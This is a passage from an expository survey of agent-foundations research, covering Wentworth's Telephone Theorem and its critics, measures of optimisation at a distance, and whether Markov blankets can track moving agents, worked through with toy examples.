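Lang's comment also offered a self-described "uncharitable summary" of the theorem. To predict $M_0$ from $M_n$, it is enough to keep the distribution of $M_0$ given $M_n$, which is a tautology, and those distributions grow closer together because a finite stock of information can't keep shrinking by large amounts. Lang suspected that Wentworth wanted a stronger result, in which familiar quantities such as averages and pressures could replace these distributions, but Lang had no idea how to find such quantities in general.

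Wentworth replies to this kind of worry that the theorem at least shows where to look. Finding a quantity that two neighbouring layers share means solving equations, which is hard but much easier than computing probabilities for distant parts of a huge network. Chan, Lang and Jenner doubt that the theorem helps even this much. One reason for doubt is that the strings' average is never exactly equal in two neighbouring layers, so a search for exact equalities would miss it. A search for approximate equalities would need a rule for how close is close enough.

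The theorem also does not guarantee that the summary is small. If every layer copies a thousand-page book without error, the summary is the whole book. The appendix quotes Wentworth citing the theorem as a reason to expect relatively low-dimensional summaries, and objects that the theorem does not imply this. Wentworth later conceded that he had relied on intuitions from physics, and that the step from deterministic constraints to low dimension is arguably invalid in general.

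The summary may also be unreadable. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. A scrambled message has as much mutual information with the original as a plain copy does, so it counts as perfectly preserved under the theorem, even though an agent at that distance could do nothing with it.

### Sender and receiver

Lang also objects to the direction of prediction. The theorem is about predicting a fixed $M_0$ from layers further and further away. But Wentworth's conclusion about abstraction concerns which features of a nearby object we should keep in order to predict things far from it. For that, the object should stay fixed while the thing we predict moves away. Lang couldn't see how the mathematics would justify throwing away any information about the nearby object.

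Mutual information is symmetric, but the summary we need depends on which way we're predicting. To estimate the original string's length from layer 100, we need only that layer's average. To predict layer 100 from the original string, we need the exact original length. Rounding it would always make the prediction slightly worse, even though only half a bit of information about it reaches layer 100.

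The pair of bits has the same problem. A summary of the source that predicts layer $n$ as well as possible has to include the noisy bit for every $n$, since a trace of that bit always remains. Leaving it out loses 0.008 bits of information at ten steps and about 0.0001 at twenty. Dropping it is sensible if we accept a small loss, but the theorem doesn't set a tolerance. To answer Lang, a version of the theorem would have to specify which features of the source can be dropped at a given distance and how much information is lost by dropping them.

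### Information that seems to come back

In ordinary life, people often recover lost information. One commenter on Wentworth's post noted that if you didn't hear something, you can ask the speaker to repeat it, perhaps weeks later. Someone can have an insight, forget it, have it again and then write a book. Requiring every intermediate layer to carry the information therefore seems too strict.

A blanket has to include everything through which the source can affect what lies beyond the blanket. A row of whispered words is therefore a chain of blankets only if nobody can go back and ask for the message again. If the speaker can repeat the message next week, the speaker's memory belongs to this week's layer, and the information was in that layer all along. If a person has the same insight twice because the same evidence is still on the desk, the desk belongs to the layer too.

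This means the theorem still holds, but it is less useful. A layer that includes every memory, notebook and desk is much larger than anything we would naturally draw between a speaker and a listener. The theorem applies to that layer as a whole, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular channel inside it, such as the conversation, carries the message.

### Finite distances

Most of the information we care about doesn't survive to infinity. *Natural Abstractions* uses the example of a spinning gear, whose speed matters to someone standing a few feet away. For someone in another galaxy, or someone who waits long enough, noise has wiped out that information. If a system has a fixed, finite number of states and the same noise at every step can turn any state into any other, no information about its past survives in the limit. The theorem holds for such a system, but only trivially,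 because the amount of information that survives is zero.

How quickly information disappears then matters, and the theorem doesn't address that. If the second bit in the earlier pair has an error rate of one in a million instead of zero, both bits are lost in the limit. But at twenty steps the first bit has practically vanished while the second is practically intact, and at a thousand steps the total is still 0.99 bits. It falls to 0.013 bits only after about a million steps. The second bit is therefore the natural summary for anyone between twenty and a thousand steps away.

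The appendix suggests looking for such plateaus, where the information hardly falls. They are easy to find when one process is far slower than another. If a system loses information at many different rates, the plateaus could merge into a slope with no obvious place to stop. Chan, Lang and Jenner leave open whether real levels of abstraction are separate or blend into one another.

A plateau can also end without warning. In the fresh room, the snapshots at steps 1, 2 and 3 each carry 0.53 bits about the room at step 0, first in the sensor, then the memory, then the heater. These steps satisfy Lang's conditions exactly. At step 4 the heater takes a new value, and the snapshot no longer carries any information about the room at step 0. Wentworth has agreed that finite distances are the right setting for the theory, and that extending his results to them was harder than he expected.

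## Agents as systems that steer distant things

If only a summary of a region reaches distant variables, most of what happens at the region's edge does not affect them. Wentworth uses this idea to explain the origin of the Cartesian boundary, the division between an agent and its environment. In 2020 he argued that this boundary exists only in a high-level description of the world.

Wentworth's example is a laptop running a short script that multiplies 12 by 5, adds 3 and prints 63. Someone looking at the screen sees the number but can't detect the voltage in a single transistor, because noisy variables in between wipe out that detail. He calls the summary of the laptop that matters to distant things its output, and the summary of distant things that matters to the laptop its input. For an agent, these two summaries are its actions and its observations. The abstraction is leaky if anything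 else about the inside of the system can be detected from far away.

This account unusually treats observations as facts about the environment that reach the agent through a noisy channel, so an agent can be wrong about its own observations. In the frozen room, the thermostat's observation would be the state of the room, and a sensor reading carries only 0.53 bits about it. The advantage is that it hardly matters where the agent begins on the receiving side, because the eye, the photoreceptors and the optic nerve carry much the same information about distant things.

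### Three problems with drawing a cut

In *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), Wentworth raises three problems with defining an agent by a cut through the graph, where arrows crossing inward are observations and arrows crossing outward are actions. Hair and air molecules constantly collide across the cut, but it seems wrong to call these collisions actions. People also shift the boundary. A driver may identify with the car, and someone who loses a limb stops identifying with it. Finally, we can draw a cut around a rock and claim that it optimises its own behaviour, since it "wants" to do whatever it does.

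Wentworth answers all three by proposing that an agent optimises variables many layers away from itself. Someone planning a party does this, and so does a reinforcement learner whose reward arrives at the end of a long causal path. He uses *The Telephone Theorem* to redefine actions and observations as the contents of the summaries that travel that far. Most collisions with air molecules then no longer count, because they affect distant things only through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. We can also cut at the driver's hands, the steering column or the front wheels without changing the summary that distant things receive, because each carries the turn that the driver chose. Wentworth suggests that we could even stop tying the boundary to a particular cut.

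This freedom leaves the agent's boundary ambiguous. A radio command to a spacecraft is the same message at the transmitter, halfway there and at the receiver, so the summary doesn't determine whether the agent ends at the antenna. That may not matter for predicting what happens to the spacecraft, but it matters for Lakin's safety criterion, which needs a definite boundary to protect. The argument also inherits the theorem's weaknesses, which matter here because a party is only finitely far away. When a commenter pointed out that tiny things such as viruses can have large effects, Wentworth agreed that a physically small interaction can still be important.

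Another commenter objected that bacteria pursue chemicals right next to them. Wentworth replied that most agents that persist are optimising their own future state, which is far away in time. But by that standard the rock again counts as an agent, because its present state strongly affects whether there will be a rock there in a hundred years. Wentworth thinks the rock fails a condition he left out of the proposal, that optimisation should hold up when the environment changes. A third commenter asked about an agent that cares only about things close to it. Wentworth answered that he probably doesn't care about such an agent, because it will stay in its corner of the universe. His definition therefore partly reflects a choice about which agents are worth studying.

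### Working backwards from a distant goal

Wentworth had his own objection when Adam Shimi first suggested to him that distance might matter. Let $X$ be the distant variables and $u(X)$ a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is. We can work backwards through the layers, a method called dynamic programming, to get a utility function over the agent's own actions:

$$u'(A) = E[u(X) \mid do(A)].$$

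The notation $do(A)$ means setting the action to $A$ and letting the rest of the world run. Suppose the thermostat's room is warm with probability 0.9 after the heater has been on and 0.1 after it has been off. If a warm room has utility 1 and a cold one 0, the expected utilities of the two actions are $u'(\text{on}) = 0.9$ and $u'(\text{off}) = 0.1$. A controller that maximizes $u'$, which depends only on the switch, behaves exactly like one that maximizes the expected utility of the room, so distance seems to add nothing to a description of the controller's behavior.

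Wentworth replies that some nearby goals have no distant equivalent, although every distant goal has a nearby one. Suppose we add a lamp that doesn't affect the room. There are now four actions, and every utility function over the room gives the same $u'$ whether the lamp is on or off. No goal about the room can therefore reproduce the goal of having the lamp on. With ten switches there are 1,024 actions, so a utility function over them has 1,024 free numbers, while one derived from a room with two states has only two.

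This shows that some goals are purely local, but it doesn't settle whether every *behaviour* serves some distant goal, which Wentworth left open in 2022.

### A partial answer in a toy world

He returned to the question in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In the paper's model, the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state, and the agent sees the whole state. Only the state at a final time $T$ has any value. By the theorem, some policies, or rules for choosing actions, aren't optimal for any assignment of values to final states, except one that values them all equally.

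The simplest example is a policy that always stays put in a world where every state is reachable from every other. If it starts in a warm room, it stays there even though it could reach a cold one, so warm must be at least as good as cold. By the same reasoning, if it starts in a cold room, cold must be at least as good as warm. The two must therefore be equally good, and the policy isn't steering toward anything.

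In the general case, let $V(S,t)$ be the highest final value that the agent can reach from state $S$ at time $t$. Suppose the policy sometimes moves to $A$ when $B$ is available and sometimes moves to $B$ when $A$ is available. If the policy is optimal, then $V(A,t) = V(B,t)$, so the final states it reaches from $A$ and $B$ must have equal value. The policies that fail are exactly those for which these equalities together require all the final states to have equal value. An approximate version replaces each equality with a small allowed difference.

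The result requires distance. If the agent could also value earlier states and actions, every policy would be optimal for some goal, because we could reward whatever the agent does.

But the test is lenient. If there are ten states and each is reachable from every other, only the last step matters, and there are ten billion rules for choosing it. A rule fails only if it sends every starting state to a different final state, as about 3.6 million rules (0.04 percent) do. Every other rule avoids at least one final state, so it is optimal for someone who dislikes that state and is indifferent among the rest. A policy chosen at random will therefore almost always pass. If we instead require one final state to be better than all the others, only ten of the ten billion rules pass. Since a rock has no alternatives to choose from, its behaviour is optimal for any values, so the theorem doesn't exclude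 an actual rock either.

Commenters found another gap, which is that choices that seem inconsistent can be optimal for values that depend on a record of the past. For example, someone might choose prize room A when entering by the front door and B when entering by the side door, because they value outcomes differently depending on the final state's record of which door they used. One commenter noted that the laws of physics preserve information, so even a wish never to use one's little finger is technically a preference about the positions and speeds of molecules in 2050. Wentworth accepted the point as "technically correct" but answered that real agents can't observe the whole microscopic state.

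That answer limits Wentworth's own theorem, which assumes that the agent observes everything. He acknowledges that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof", so the theorem does not cover a thermostat that measures the room only through a noisy sensor. Wentworth has shown that the criterion is non-trivial in a toy world, but he has not shown this for agents that observe their surroundings through a boundary.

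### Bits of optimisation can only fall

Wentworth also wanted to measure how much an agent steers distant things. For example, suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble ends up in one of the four lowest slots. This halves the number of possibilities twice, which counts as two bits of optimisation. Two bits is also the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, $\log_2(16/4) = 2$.

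For an agent, let $M_0 = A$ be its actions and $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ the layers between it and its target. $P_{\text{opt}}$ is the actual distribution, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference distribution in which something else determines the actions. Only the agent differs between the two, so $P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$ is the same in both. The bits of optimisation at layer $i$ are

$$D_i = D\big(P_{\text{opt}}(M_i)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(M_i)\big).$$

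Wentworth's theorem is that $D_{i+1} \le D_i$. To prove it, take the divergence for two neighbouring layers together and split it in two ways:

$$D_i + \underbrace{D(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)}_{=\,0} \;=\; D_{i+1} + \underbrace{D(M_i \mid M_{i+1})}_{\ge\, 0}.$$

Each conditional term is the average divergence between the two distributions of one layer, given the other layer. The first is zero because both distributions use the same rule for getting from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$. The second can't be negative, so $D_i \ge D_{i+1}$.

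A heater that someone keeps on shows 1 bit of optimisation compared with one set by a fair coin. The room follows the heater with an error rate of 0.1, so it is warm with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, which is 0.531 bits. A wall thermometer that copies the room with the same error rate shows 0.320 bits. Leon Lang pointed out that this decrease is a known result, an information-theoretic version of the second law of thermodynamics.

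The bound applies to choice among outcomes, so a few bits can still have enormous consequences. One commenter imagined sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. Wentworth agreed that this takes little optimisation, but noted that the sender would need more bits to choose the superintelligence's goal.

### The choice of reference

The number of bits depends heavily on the reference distribution. Another commenter considered a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. In an hour, a player could bring about only events that already had a probability of at least $2^{-36{,}000{,}000}$. This assumes that without the player the inputs would be random. A critic replied that if nobody plays, there are no key presses at all. The actual inputs then have probability zero under the reference, and the bound is infinite. The heater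 has the same problem:

| Reference for the heater | Bits at the heater | Bits in the room | Bits in the room with the distributions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| On half the time | 1 | 0.531 | 0.737 |
| On nine times in ten | 0.152 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Always off | infinite | 2.536 | 2.536 |

The theorem holds in every row, but the values for the same warm room range from 0.036 to 2.536 bits. Wentworth lists several possible references, such as uniformly random outputs or those of an untrained neural network, and says they have different interpretations. He agreed that where the reference comes from was beyond the scope of his work.

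The last column reflects the asymmetry of KL divergence, which Lang found hard to interpret. He also observed that shifting a normal distribution far from its original position gives a large divergence without reducing the number of likely states. A shift of ten standard deviations gives a divergence of 72 bits. This seems acceptable if optimisation means steering, because someone who heats a house from 5 to 20 degrees has steered its temperature even if it varies as much as before.

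As a remedy, Lang suggested always using a uniform reference, so that the bits measure how much the agent narrows the range of outcomes. But later layers can then gain bits, as an objection about file compression suggests. A commenter argued that removing junk from a file early on can make later compression more effective, so optimisation seems to grow with distance. Another commenter replied that KL divergence doesn't measure file size. Replacing every English word with the file "0" saves only a few bytes, but the divergence is infinite because "0" was never a possible word.

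A version of the first commenter's numbers shows how both can be right. Start with 128 equally likely states. A cleaner keeps only the first 64, a change of 1 bit by either measure. A compressor then merges the first 64 states in groups of four and the other 64 in pairs. The uncertainty falls to 4 bits with the cleaner and 5.5 without it, so the cleaner's advantage has grown from 1 bit to 1.5. The KL divergence between the two distributions is still exactly 1 bit. The theorem still holds because the compressor is part of both distributions, and Wentworth intended to count only the difference that the first optimiser makes. The difference in uncertainty grows because the compressor turns a uniform reference distribution into an uneven one.

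### Layers out of order, and agents that look first

Lang also questioned whether the layers have to follow the direction of the arrows. In the chain $M_0 \to M_2 \to M_1$, the probabilities of $M_2$ given $M_1$ depend on how likely each value of $M_2$ was to begin with, which differs between the two distributions. If we call the thermometer layer 1 and the room layer 2, the bits fall from 1 to 0.320 and then rise to 0.531. Lang proposed requiring every variable in one layer to come after every variable in the previous layer.

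Wentworth doubted that this was necessary, since a sequence of nested blankets can always be written as a chain. Lang's example isn't such a sequence, because the thermometer doesn't screen the heater off from the room. For real blankets, we can imagine a switch inside the first one that selects how the agent chooses its actions. Each later blanket screens off the switch, so the next layer's probabilities given that blanket can't depend on the switch, whichever way the arrows point. This assumes that the agent's choices don't depend on anything further out.

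Agents that observe the world break that assumption. Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability, and a room is comfortable only if the heater is on in cold weather and off in mild weather. A good thermostat has the heater on half the time, as a coin toss would, so the heater alone shows zero bits. But the thermostat keeps the room comfortable all the time, while a coin toss would do so half the time, a difference of 1 bit. The theorem applies again if layer 0 includes both the weather and the heater, because the missing bit is in the correlation between them.

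Wentworth gives an abstract version of this example in *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?* (2023), which measures optimisation by how much an outcome reveals about a randomly assigned goal. He conjectured that observing some number of bits adds at most that many bits of optimisation, and then found a counterexample. A channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one who has seen it gets about a million bits through. The gain can be arbitrarily large, as dr s (2023) notes in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*. Counting only the bits at an agent's outputs can therefore badly underestimate what it can do at a distance.

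### Jammed heaters and clumsy agents

The count can also be positive when there is no agent. A heater whose switch has jammed on gets the same 1 bit as one that someone deliberately keeps on, because KL divergence measures any departure from the reference, whether or not it serves a goal.

*Optimisation Measures* tries to account for the goal. It lists six conditions for a measure, including that more expected utility should always mean more optimisation, and proves that any measure that meets all six is expected utility on a different scale. A proposal from Scott Garrabrant drops one condition. It scores an agent by the smallest disturbance, measured by KL divergence from the default, that would have achieved a result at least as good. If the room would otherwise be warm half the time, the jammed heater scores 0.74 bits for someone who wants warmth and, under a matching rule for bad results,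 $-0.53$ bits for someone who wants the room cold. These scores distinguish help from harm, but we have to supply the goal.

Shimi objected that telling a rock from a human is easy, and that the hard case is an incompetent agent whose workings we don't understand. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, address this case with a graded measure of how well we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it optimises a given utility function. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it. If the mouse went the wrong way one time in ten, supposing that it wants cheese would still predict its moves better than a coin toss would. A clumsy agent therefore gets a lower score instead of none. We can also apply the measure to a chosen set of variables without knowing the utility function, but we still have to identify the decision.

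Choosing the reference requires a similar decision about the boundary. A comment on *Optimisation Measures* quotes a passage from *Meaning and Agency* about a friend who drives you to an airport in an unfamiliar city. You might measure the friend's optimisation by comparing the drive with one that takes random turns. But you expect your friend to get you to the airport whichever turns they take, so that baseline requires you to ignore the friend's competence while keeping the roads and traffic as they are. *Meaning and Agency* argues that you must first decide what counts as part of the agent, so the measure is better for checking an agent you have already located than for finding one.

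A commenter on *Optimization at a Distance* illustrated the difficulty with a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock. Compared with a rock in a random state, this rock steers distant events, although the person seems to be the optimiser. A boundary around the rock alone looks wrong, but the commenter was also unhappy with one around the person alone or around both. Wentworth replied that some boundaries are clearly more natural than others, but that he had given only necessary conditions and could not yet fully say which ones are.

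## Objects and agents that move

The thermostat stays in place, so the same variables can represent it at every step. But nobody can predict which patch of water the bacterium's tumbles will take it to as it swims toward sugar, so the variables that represent it can't be fixed in advance. In a model built from physics, the nodes would be properties of small patches of space at particular moments, and the bacterium would pass from node to node along a route that depends on what it meets.

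Sam Eisenstat argued that no structural blanket can follow an agent whose path differs between possible histories, and Abram Demski published the argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023). A structural blanket is one set of nodes for all possible histories, so it can't follow an agent that goes left in one and right in another. It can follow an agent that moves at a steady speed in a known direction, because every moment has its own nodes and the blanket can include different places at different times.

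*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates this with a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. A region that covers both paths always includes some empty air, while one that stops before the hop misses the grasshopper afterwards.

Demski called it a mathematical error to identify a blanket by waiting to see which way the agent goes, because a blanket is a fact about the model's probabilities, which cover both paths. If we knew the value of every variable, no variable would give us new information about another, and any set of nodes would count as a blanket.

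### The smallest case

In a world with three cells, L, M and R, an agent sits in the middle cell, M, at step 0 and carries a private fair bit $K$. A coin toss outside the agent then sends it left or right. At step 1, either L or R contains the agent and its bit, and the other is empty.

Suppose we fix a region in advance that follows the left path, so it contains M at step 0 and L at step 1. If the agent goes left, cell R is empty and reveals nothing about the bit. If the agent goes right, R reveals the bit completely. The leak is therefore

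$$I(K;R_1) = H(K) - H(K \mid R_1) = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 \text{ bits},$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Adding the coin toss to the blanket doesn't help, because $I(K;R_1 \mid \text{coin})$ is also 0.5.

| Region fixed in advance | Bits of $K$ that leak | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| M at step 0 only | 1 | The agent has left by step 1 |
| M, then L | 0.5 | Half the time the agent is in R |
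| M, then R | 0.5 | Half the time the agent is in L |
| M, then both L and R | 0 | It always contains an empty cell |

Longer journeys make the choice worse. If the agent takes ten such steps along a line, it can end up in any of 11 cells. A region that includes only the most likely cell at step 10 leaks about 0.75 bits to the others. A region that leaks nothing must include all 11 cells, ten of which are empty.

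Biehl, Ikegami and Polani raised this objection before Demski's post, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (2016). They imagined a model of the whole biosphere and argued that it must allow for organisms that replace their matter, move around, and could have acted differently. Nodes that represent particles fail the first requirement, and nodes that represent places fail the second. An earlier algorithm by Krakauer and colleagues meets both by selecting the agent's variables separately at each time step. But the measures it uses average over all histories, so it selects the same variables whether the organism walks left or right. Biehl and colleagues concluded that any fixed division of the nodes has this problem.

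They thought Friston's soup did better, because its links depend on which particles come close to one another in a given run. They were less sure that the method would work for nodes that represent places, whose links never change.

### A blanket that travels

In a reply to Demski's post, Wentworth said its notion of a blanket was too narrow, because a blanket doesn't have to be a set of nodes. Demski gave the temperature and lighting of an agent's skin as examples of other variables that could form a blanket. The physical state of the world determines both, but not in a simple way, because the skin keeps moving.

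In the three-cell world, we can define one variable as the contents of the cell the agent occupies and another as the contents of the cell it doesn't. The second is always "empty", so it carries no information about the private bit, even together with the agent's position. This requires the inside and the outside to move along with the blanket. If the outside were the fixed cell R, it would reveal the bit half the time, even to someone who knew the agent's position.

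Demski withdrew the post's conclusion and marked it "no longer endorsed", explaining that he had needlessly assumed that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model. The argument against structural blankets still stands. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark holds that the boundaries of living agents are neither unique nor stationary. He sees this as support for the view that minds extend into bodies and tools, rather than as a defect.

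Wentworth had expected more objections, so he raised one himself. To know which function of the physical variables is the blanket, we need to know where the agent will be, but if we know that, we seem to have found the agent already. He considered this objection basically correct. He still thought that agents' boundaries are Markov blankets, but conceded that the simplest version of the idea is missing something about where the agent is.

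Demski disagreed with the concession, because knowing the temperature of the skin doesn't tell you where the skin is. That is true of the variable's value, but to define the variable we need a rule that finds the skin in every possible state of the world. Such a rule is most of what a theory of boundaries was meant to provide. Demski's original post had similarly argued that someone who can build a model with one node for each moment of the agent's life, wherever the agent is, doesn't need a blanket to find the agent.

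### Inputs and outputs for a moving boundary

According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied by Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions. The nodes of a structural blanket have arrows in the graph, so we can say which ones carry influence inward and which carry it outward. Skin temperature isn't a node, so it has no arrows, and Demski found it hard to see how such a variable could have the causal properties that inputs and outputs need.

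Time order restores part of what is lost, because it shows which side of a boundary helps to predict the other's future. Critch's infiltration compares one moment with the next, and the four factors in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* can travel with the agent. This comparison doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed one side.

A commenter suggested causal abstraction for that purpose. We would build a high-level causal model with variables like "the agent's bit" and "the agent's position", and a map that assigns a high-level state to each low-level one. Intervening at the low level and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map first and then making the corresponding high-level intervention.

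The comment doesn't work this out, but the three-cell world shows what it would involve. Setting the agent's bit to 1 at the high level corresponds to writing 1 in whichever cell the agent occupies, so the cell to change differs between histories. Some low-level changes also have no high-level counterpart. For example, writing a 1 in L when the agent is in R creates two agents, which the high-level model can't represent. The map therefore has to specify which interventions are permitted. Causal abstraction could give a moving boundary genuine inputs and outputs, but only if we can already recognise the agent in each low-level state.

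### Patterns in place of variables

Biehl and colleagues proposed identifying agents with spatiotemporal patterns rather than with variables. Such a pattern is a set of nodes with particular values, such as "M contains a 1 at step 0 and L contains a 1 at step 1". A pattern occurs in some histories and not others, so different histories can contain agents in different places.

Their standard example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change by a simple rule. A glider is a small arrangement of cells that reproduces itself a little further along the diagonal every few steps. After a while it occupies none of its original cells, but we still call it the same glider.

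Nearly all patterns are of no interest, so there has to be a test for the ones that hold together. Martin Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), requires every part of a pattern to make every other part more probable. The score of a pattern $x$ is

$$\iota(x) = \min_{\pi} \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)},$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of dividing the pattern into two or more parts $x_b$. A pattern counts as an entity if its score is above zero. Half a soap bubble, for example, almost never occurs without the other half, whereas a monkey's leg hardly affects the chance of finding part of a tree trunk.

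The pattern "1 in M, then 1 in L" has probability 1/4. Its two parts have probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, whose product is 1/8, so its score is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The pattern "1 in M, then R empty" also has probability 1/4, but this equals the product of its parts' probabilities, so it scores zero and the test correctly rejects it.

The test is worse at finding the agent's edge. If we add "R empty" to the first pattern, the score is still 1 bit, because an agent in L guarantees that R is empty. By this test, both the agent alone and the agent plus an empty cell are entities. This may be acceptable for gliders, since the version in the thesis includes a layer of white cells around the black ones, but the test alone doesn't exclude the empty air that made structural blankets unsatisfactory.

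Patterns also need a substitute for inputs and outputs, because a pattern's values are fixed, so it can't act differently. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) compares an entity with entities in other possible histories. An entity performs an action at time $t$ if another entity could occupy the same variables at $t$, with the same surroundings, but differ from it at $t+1$. It's an "extent action" if the two occupy different variables at $t+1$, and a "value action" if they occupy the same variables with different values. To define perceptions, we hold the entity's past fixed and group together all surroundings that give the same probabilities for what it becomes next.

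By these definitions, the agent in the three-cell world perceives the coin. Its step to the left isn't an action, because the coin determines it. If the step were random and nothing outside the agent determined it, going left would be an extent action. Biehl and Polani accept that random events therefore count as actions. They leave it to the choice of entities, or a later definition of goals, to exclude such events.

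Biehl and Polani can define perception uniquely only if two entities with the same past can never occur together and then diverge. The agent and the agent plus an empty cell have the same past, occur together and then diverge, so in this small world the entities that pass the first test don't have uniquely defined perceptions. Biehl and Polani also note that nobody had yet found information measures for extent actions, the actions that matter most for an agent that moves.

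### Pointing to a flower

Wentworth had already worked on tracking a moving object in *Pointing to a Flower* (2020). His example is a simulation of a garden that computes the position of every molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program must then track the flower so that it can list the flower's molecules at any later time or draw the flower without the background.

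His proposal uses a region's summary for distant variables. We choose a region of space and time that starts out at the user's boundary and whose summary contains a locally minimal amount of information, meaning that no small change to the region would reduce that amount.

A region that follows the flower needs only a modest summary. The flower's shape and colour affect distant things, such as insects and people's eyes, but noise in the surrounding air wipes out information about the exact arrangement of its cells. If the flower moves and the region doesn't, the later flower counts as something far away. Its cells are still arranged much as they were at the start, so the summary has to include that arrangement, which takes far more information.

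Wentworth tested the idea on cases that defeat simpler rules:

| Simpler rule for "this flower" | Where it fails | Why the smallest summary does better |
|---|---|---|
| The molecules inside the boundary at the start | The flower replaces most of its molecules | The arrangement of the cells outlasts the molecules |
| Whatever is in the original place | The flower moves | A region left behind needs a larger summary |
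| Whatever looks like the original picture | The flower blooms or wilts, or another looks the same | The internal structure persists, and a lookalike has a different one |
| A recurring pattern in the data | There may be no other flowers | The rule needs only this flower at different times |
| Dense matter connected to the original region | Someone dunks the flower in water | Water wipes out fine detail at least as well as air |
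| Cells with the flower's DNA and their immediate surroundings | A microscopy technique swells the flower until its cells burst | The arrangement survives the swelling |

When the flower rots away completely, the region ends, because almost nothing afterwards depends on its former structure.

### Whether the criterion can follow an uncertain path

Eisenstat's argument also applies to this proposal if the region is a fixed set of spacetime variables. In the three-cell world, the summary for a region that follows either the left or the right path has to include 0.5 bits about the private bit. The summary for the region with both cells needs none. So the region with both cells, which includes the empty one, scores better on the criterion whenever the probabilities cover both directions.

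One possible fix is to treat the path as known and only the internal details as uncertain. Once we know that the agent went left, the region on the left leaks nothing and the one on the right leaks the whole bit. This suits the garden, where the program can track where everything goes. Wentworth also points out that we can use the criterion without knowing the flower's internal structure, as long as our model includes a structure that persists. But the region now depends on the history, and we have to decide which facts count as the path and which as the contents. Wentworth's later concession about "where the agent is" concerns the same gap.

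The region with both cells still ties with the correct one at zero bits. A rule about the boundaries themselves might break such ties. Wentworth uses one for a different reason, which is to rule out bizarre regions that shrink the summary by also following every particle that ever touched the flower. He adds the complexity of the boundary to the information in the summary and looks for a region where the total is small.

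He doesn't say how to measure complexity or how much weight to give it, and these choices can change the result. Suppose that one bit of boundary description counts the same as one bit of summary. Following an agent through ten unpredictable turns then adds ten bits to the boundary description. If the agent carries only one private bit, following it saves at most one bit, so the best region is a simple one that loses the agent. A flower has so much persistent detail that following it saves far more bits than it adds. The criterion therefore works best for objects with rich internal structure, and may lose simple ones that move erratically.

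Fine detail about the flower can also travel away from it. A physicist could map the inside of the flower with microwaves from several metres away. Wentworth answers that we can count the microwaves as near the flower, and that they lose their information soon after they hit something else, unless an instrument records it. A scanner that stores the complete structure is a harder case because its record stays correlated with the flower. We could make the summary smaller by counting the scanner's memory as part of the flower.

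### Petals, halves and copies

A petal is also an object, and Wentworth expects a region that follows a petal to be another local minimum. Whether the user finds the petal or the flower depends on the boundary they start with. We can refer to "the north half of the flower", but he argues that no locally smallest summary defines it, just as there is no natural answer to where a particular cubic metre of air is five minutes later. That cubic metre could be the same place, the same molecules, or a volume that drifts with the wind.

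He allows that a culture might have a word for the north half if that half got more sun and so mattered to other things. What counts as an object then depends on which distant variables we care about, though he thinks the options remain very limited.

A critic replied that the criterion also accepts objects nobody would think of, such as the flower minus one particular cell. Wentworth agreed, but argued that once someone points to this object, we can all keep track of it. The critic also noted that people recognise the seat of a chair made from a single piece of plastic, although nothing separates the seat from the rest of the chair. Wentworth suggested that we track the chair and then locate the seat relative to it.

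Another commenter thought that image-recognition software had nearly solved the problem. Wentworth objected that such software can't distinguish two similar flowers without extra training. The commenter replied that commercial systems identify faces they were never trained on, and that others track movement by using an object's history. These systems may well track a flower in practice, but they don't provide the definition Wentworth wanted of what makes it one object.

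When a bacterium divides, or someone builds a second ship from the discarded planks of the first, more than one region can be a local minimum, so there can be several answers. Wentworth regards this as a success because people hesitate over the same cases. The ambiguity matters more for agents, since we may need to know which successor an earlier goal or promise belongs to.

### A world without chance

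If everything about the world is certain, no variable carries information about any other, and a summary contains no information. Wentworth could get uncertainty from quantum noise, random starting conditions, or an observer who doesn't know every detail. He wasn't fully satisfied with these answers, because a superintelligence that knew the position of every molecule should still be able to use the concept of a flower.

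He therefore proposed that the summary also contain whatever we need to predict distant variables after an intervention. If the agent in the three-cell world is certain to go left, flipping its bit changes what we find in L and leaves R empty, so we can tell without probabilities that the region on the left is the correct one. But Wentworth also allows interventions on distant variables. If we flip the coin, the agent goes right and carries its bit out of the region. Eisenstat's problem then returns unless we exclude interventions that change the agent's path.

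Wentworth also hopes that chaos would make small interventions on single molecules look like noise from far away. He calls this answer "very hand-wavy".

### The wave that nobody has followed

Simulating a garden molecule by molecule is impractical, so Wentworth suggested a trial on a wave. The particles in a wave change all the time, the wave moves and can change shape, and there may be similar waves nearby. No one seems to have published a report of running this trial.

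One commenter liked the idea but thought a wave was too clean an example, since it wouldn't test whether the program can tell a flower from one of its petals. A smooth wave may also have too little internal detail. Its height, width and speed describe it almost completely, and all of them affect the surrounding water. The criterion depends on details that persist within the object and are invisible from outside, so a fair test would need a moving pattern that has such details.

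## Detecting moving boundaries from data

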